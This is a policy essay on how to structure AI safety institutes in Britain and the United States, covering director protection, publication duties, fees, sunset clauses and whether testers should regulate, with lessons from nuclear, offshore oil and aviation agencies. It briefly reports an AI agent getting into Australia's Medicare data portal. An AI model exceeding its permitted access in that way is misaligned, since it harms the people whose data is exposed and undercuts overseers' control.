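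A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits dismissal. In 1976 Congress gave FBI directors a single ten-year term but did not restrict the president's power to remove them, and President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. The OBR's chair, who is appointed for five years, has stronger protection because the chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss them. Parliament could copy that arrangement for the AI Security Institute, but a weak director would then be hard to replace, which matters in a field where the work changes every year.

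Congress has limited freedom to protect an agency's leaders from dismissal. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) explains that the Supreme Court has rejected agencies whose leaders the president cannot remove, apart from the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. Sunstein wants a five-member AI commission but thinks Congress probably could not make it independent. A president could instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for good cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention. A limit on dismissal might survive for a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, because that director would rank below a commissioner and older court decisions let Congress protect some officials at that level.

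Protecting a leader's job does not prevent conflicts with the leader's outside interests. ARIA was set up by statute, yet Matt Clifford intended to remain its chair while working for Anthropic. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked at what point stepping aside from individual decisions would no longer be enough. A law that makes a director hard to remove should therefore also bar the director from working for an AI developer.

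A duty to publish would address the problem the American center has had since June 2026, when the administration stopped its reports. The institute would have to publish a summary of each test by a fixed deadline, say 60 days after the model's release, and state what kinds of detail it had withheld. British MPs asked for most of this in 2024. Computer Weekly reported that they wanted the government to name the models the institute had tested, summarize the findings, and say which developers had refused to make changes or give access.

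Food safety offers some evidence that a duty to publish can work. The European Food Safety Authority assesses pesticides and food additives. After a long dispute over secret studies of the weedkiller glyphosate, the European Union changed the law to require the authority to publish the studies that companies submit, starting in March 2021. A company can ask it to keep parts confidential but has to justify the request. Companies still submit their studies because they can't sell the product otherwise.

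AI developers can sell a model without showing it to an institute, so a duty to publish might lead them to share less. Under the American draft, the center would need a company's consent to release anything the company had supplied, and no government could use the information to regulate that company's activity. This would reassure developers but also let them veto much of what the public learns. The draft is better on developers' own reports about their models. A company that removed passages would have to describe and justify what it removed, and keep the original text for at least five years.

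### Money, people and new tasks

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has about the strongest funding protection an American agency can get. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. That July, Congress cut the cap by almost half. Protected funding had kept the bureau safe from opponents who could only block a budget, but it was little help once opponents ran the bureau and had a majority in Congress.

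Fees are another way to avoid the yearly vote. The American draft would let the center charge auditors and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and spend the money without asking Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies since 1992, and in return agreed to decide on applications by set deadlines. Reviews became much faster. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The fees may have done less harm than the deadlines the agency agreed to in return. An AI institute could charge fees without agreeing to test deadlines, though paying developers will ask for them.

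Hiring powers last longer when legislators can see results. In 1998 Congress let DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, hire a small number of outside scientists without the usual procedures and pay them more. The power was an experiment with an end date, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. The scientists still served temporary terms of about four years, with a possible extension. A permanent power to hire experts for limited terms would also suit an AI institute well.

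The American draft would let the Commerce Secretary appoint any number of technical staff outside the ordinary rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, which was $289,400 in 2025, almost 50% more than the top of the General Schedule. This power would expire after three years, though a separate clause would permanently remove a limit of 15 experts from the law governing NIST. The main drawback of such powers is unfairness, since colleagues on ordinary pay do similar work for less. They also carry the risk of patronage, which worries Britain's Civil Service Commission.

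No AI institute has published a written test for accepting tasks, although the British founding paper came close when it promised research that nobody else could or would do. A fuller test might ask a minister to answer four questions before the institute starts:

1. Which part of the institute's purpose does the task serve?
2. Could another body do it without secret information or early access to models?
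3. How many technical staff does it need, and which work will they leave?
4. When will it end, or when will somebody review it?

Suppose the Home Office asks for six people to study AI-assisted fraud. The work partly serves the institute's purpose, but banks and the police could do much of it, so the institute might offer two people for six months to explain what new models can do. The Home Office would pay for the rest of the work itself. Multitask theory suggests that the most important question is what other work the request would displace.

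The British government already has two procedures of this kind. Under the "new burdens" doctrine, a department that gives local councils an additional duty has to estimate the cost and pay for it. The National Audit Office found in 2015 that departments generally accepted the doctrine but seldom checked whether their estimates had been right. A department's top official can also object that spending would be improper or poor value, and then needs a written direction from the minister to go ahead, which is normally made public.

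An institute's director could have a similar right to object to a task. The minister would keep the final say but would have to put the decision in writing. In a crisis, this would cause a delay of a few hours. A larger danger is that staff come to treat the test as just a form to fill in, which is the kind of goal displacement Merton described.

### Expiry dates and periodic review

An expiry date is meant to stop a body from outliving its usefulness. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen pointed out that it mainly shifts the burden of acting from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to pass a repeal, to its supporters, who must pass a renewal or let the law lapse. Supporters may find a temporary law easier to pass at first, since doubters concede less, but they have to win another vote later.

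Gersen thought neither temporary nor permanent laws were better in general, but he argued that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, about which legislators know little. Advanced AI closely fits this description. He reasoned that a temporary law lets legislators decide again when they have better information. It also gives them some power over the agency, whose officials have to explain their work if they want a renewal.

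The protection a body gives up can be large. Suppose opponents of a permanent act have a 2 percent chance of repealing it in any year, and supporters of a temporary act have an 80 percent chance of renewing it every three years. The chances that each act is still in force just after nine years are:

permanent: 0.98⁹ = 0.83, or 83 percent

temporary: 0.80³ = 0.51, or 51 percent

Renewal would have to be about 94 percent likely each time to give the same protection as the permanent act. These figures are invented, and an institute can outlive its statute, since both existing institutes operate without one. But the figures show why a three-year expiry date is a lot to accept in exchange for legal status.

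Many American states have tried expiry dates. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. The laws gave agencies closing dates and required a review before each one. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took legislators and officials a lot of time, lobbyists crowded the hearings, and few sizable agencies closed. But Kearney found that many officials thought the reviews had made agencies more efficient and accountable.

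Texas has had a system for closing unneeded state agencies since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most agencies about every 12 years. Its staff assess whether the state still needs each agency and whether another could do the work. An agency under review closes unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it. By the commission's own count, Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more. Most of the agencies the commission reviewed survived with changes to the laws that govern them.

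A closing date also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to expire. Nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a routine bill to extend the board and several other agencies. He did so to force a special session on other matters, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature extended the agencies that summer.

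Most of the benefit in Texas came from the review, while the expiry deadline caused the trouble in 2017. A law could give an AI institute regular reviews without an expiry date by requiring outside experts to examine it every five years, publish their findings and get a written answer from ministers. Legislators might ignore such a report, though they cannot ignore an expiry date. The American draft sets an expiry date but requires no outside review. Instead, the center would report each year to two committees of Congress on its own budget, goals and staffing.

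### The Atomic Energy Commission

These rules assume that an institute's duties are compatible. If they conflict, a fixed-term director and a secure budget may only help the institute pursue the wrong duty more effectively. The usual remedy is to separate the duties, as the United States did with those of the Atomic Energy Commission.

A 1954 act of Congress let private companies build nuclear power stations. The act told the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage the new industry and also to protect the public from it. The commission recognized early that these duties conflicted, and in 1961 it made its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the manager in charge of development.

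That internal split did not extend to the research. Regulators needed to know whether emergency cooling water would reach a reactor's core after a pipe broke, but the division that developed reactors controlled the experiments. Its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor over the safety of existing ones. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the water failed to reach the core. The commission then held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973, at which scientists from its own laboratories said they doubted its safety rules.

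The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new research administration, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over development and weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, took over safety. Critics of nuclear power wanted a regulator that did not promote the industry. President Nixon had also asked for a separate licensing agency after the 1973 oil embargo, partly in the hope that it would approve power stations faster.

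Four years later, a reactor overseen by the new commission partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential inquiry found that the commission had concentrated on licensing new plants at the expense of safety in existing ones. It also found that some of the old promotional attitude remained, which is unsurprising because the regulatory staff had come from the old commission and brought their habits and procedures with them. Although the staff changed how they worked only after the accident, the split was probably still worth making, because it gave the regulators control of their own safety research and let critics judge the new commission on safety alone.

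Splitting an agency does not bind later legislators either. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

### The offshore oil agency

The Interior Department created one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), in 1982 to lease seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the proceeds, and enforce safety rules on the rigs. The payments typically exceeded $10 billion a year. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

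The agency's reputation was already poor. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that staff who handled oil payments in Colorado took gifts from companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with company employees. It seemed obvious that an agency which earned billions from drilling would not police it properly. On 19 May 2010, before any inquiry into the explosion had reported, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

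In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan argues that this explanation was too easy, because people readily blame combined duties after a disaster without checking whether the combination caused it. The revenue staff in the scandal worked in a different division and a different state from the engineers who oversaw drilling in the Gulf, so the agency had already largely separated these functions. The agency favored drilling because elected politicians did, and a separate safety agency would have answered to the same politicians. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties had pressed for more offshore oil, and President Obama announced a plan to open new areas three weeks before the explosion.

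Carrigan's argument has limits. A second inspector general's report, released a month after the explosion, described safety inspectors in Louisiana who had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from the companies they inspected, so the problem was not confined to the revenue staff. Carrigan's own comparison of American agencies also found that regulators with other duties tended to perform worse than those without. Carrigan argues that governments sometimes have to accept worse performance because splitting related duties makes them harder to coordinate. Officials who choose where companies may drill, for example, need to know how dangerous drilling there would be.

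Events after the break-up support Carrigan more than Salazar. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the new safety bureau was still carrying out investigations, environmental checks and enforcement under policies from before the explosion. The old agency had also been understaffed, with about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and dividing it did not by itself add inspectors.

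Both cases involve combining safety with another aim, such as growth or revenue. The American AI center has also been told to do both, by testing models and promoting American AI. The draft would write this combination into law by having the center accelerate AI adoption and oversee audits of AI developers. Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth. A move would remove that conflict but could create others, since defense officials would want to use the models as well as test them.

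### Should the tester become the regulator?

The Atomic Energy Commission is a weak argument for separating testing from regulation, because both serve safety. One reason to combine them is that a regulator could require developers to hand over a model. Another is that experts are scarce, and Britain would not need to find a second hundred specialists. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making the AI Security Institute an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. For the United States, it wants a permanent agency outside the Commerce Department.

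Britain also has many regulators that deal with some part of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that "no single body co-ordinates" them, which leaves gaps where people harmed by AI cannot get redress. Another regulator could make this worse unless Parliament also gave it the job of coordinating the others.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes the opposite view. It argues that the British institute should be an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers and should not become a regulator. The best evidence for keeping regulation separate comes from aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes and other hazards. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which had no such power,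 began collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns, and has received more than two million reports. A developer's engineers may likewise tell a research institute about a strange result that they would show to a regulator only after consulting a lawyer.

A tester that approved models would have a reason to defend its past decisions. If it found a serious fault in a model it had already approved, publishing the fault would mean admitting a mistake. It would also have to spend more time on legal procedure, since developers could challenge its refusals in court.

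European food law suggests a way to get most of the benefits of both. A company must give its evidence to the Food Safety Authority, which assesses the risk, but the European Commission and national governments decide whether to allow the product. The assessors are guaranteed access to the evidence but cannot ban anything. For AI, Parliament could require developers to give the institute their models before release and let a minister or a separate regulator decide how to act on its findings. This would lose the trust that comes from voluntary cooperation, because developers would know the findings could lead to a ban, but the testers would not have to defend a past approval.

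The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also distinguishes between the two roles. In its November report, it stresses that the institute "is not a regulator" and that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament and draws on the institute's research. The committee found that Britain lacks a legal right of access to models, a power to restrict or halt their deployment, compulsory incident reporting, and safeguards for irreversible releases. It wants one strategy to set out how old and new laws would fit together.

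The government's full reply is due in January 2027. In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has since ruled out compulsory independent testing, which removes the part of the plan that would help the institute most. Australia may move first. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported in November that the Australian government had proposed a regulator after an AI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

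American proposals have become much stronger since the draft of June 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress by early December, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can stop a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed private auditors; the center runs its own evaluations | Nobody, though courts could fine developers that broke the reporting rules | Developers can ignore an auditor's advice |
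| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs | A delay in approval delays every release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Most measures start after 18 months |

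The SAFE AI Act would change the center most. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The center could require developers to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The center would change from a tester into a regulator of both how companies develop AI and what they release.

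The bill would be an enormous change for an office with fewer than 70 people. Most of its powers would start after an 18-month delay, which gives the center some time to recruit. If the bill became law in early 2027, those powers would start in the second half of 2028, around the presidential election, and a new president could appoint the people who first used them. But the Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once.

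Bills that rely on private auditors would spare the center most of the work and let it stay closer to research. They would also create a new danger, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress had given the FAA a clearer purpose in 1996 by removing its duty to promote air travel, but the agency still failed when it handed too much of the checking to the company. The June draft tries to prevent this by having the center set conflict-of-interest rules and suspend auditors who break them. This work suits a testing institute, because staff who test models themselves can recognize a superficial audit.

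Developers disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator cannot block a release, with Anthropic's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry pays to police stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Such a body could pay market salaries and would be hard for a president to take over. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so each would have far more influence over it than any one of some 3,000 brokerage firms has over the securities regulator.

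### Where the rules conflict

The more firmly a law protects an institute's purpose, the harder it is to change that purpose when the danger changes. In 2023 the British government put biased outputs among the first things to test for and hardly mentioned AI systems that do their own research. By late 2026 the institute's directors were writing to the prime minister about such systems. A statute that copied the 2023 list would have kept testers working on outdated priorities. If the statute had defined the institute's purpose only as "AI risks", any minister could redefine the work without asking Parliament.

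Parliament could use the act to set out the institute's purpose in one sentence, its duty to publish, and the rules on appointing and dismissing the director. The list of dangers to test for could go in a yearly plan, which the institute would write and ministers could amend. Their amendments would be made public, so they could still steer the work, but not secretly. The arrangement would fail if the stated purpose turned out to be wrong, and correcting it might take a long time. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the jobs of both promoting and regulating nuclear power in 1954, and took 20 years to separate them.

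Expiry dates make hiring harder. An engineer who joined the American center one year after the draft became law would have only two years left under its hiring powers, too short for the four-year terms that seem to suit technical work. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting existing contracts run their full length even if the law lapsed.

A narrow purpose can weaken an institute politically. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has few natural supporters, because it hands out no money and often annoys ministers. The bond market's role in protecting it became clear only in September 2022, when the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because the forecast was missing, and in 2024 Parliament required the Treasury to request one before any large change to taxes or spending.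 If ministers ignored an AI institute, bond investors would not react within hours, so the institute may need a few useful extra tasks to keep allies in other departments. A written test would make it easier to choose those tasks openly.

Industry fees and expiry dates are each defensible, but they work badly together. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay them. Under the American draft, the center would depend partly on developers' fees, and its legal basis would expire after three years. Developers would know when the center needed their support in Congress and could ask for less demanding tests in return. The expiry clause covers only the section that creates the center, so developers could still have a duty to report dangerous incidents when there was no director to receive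 the reports.
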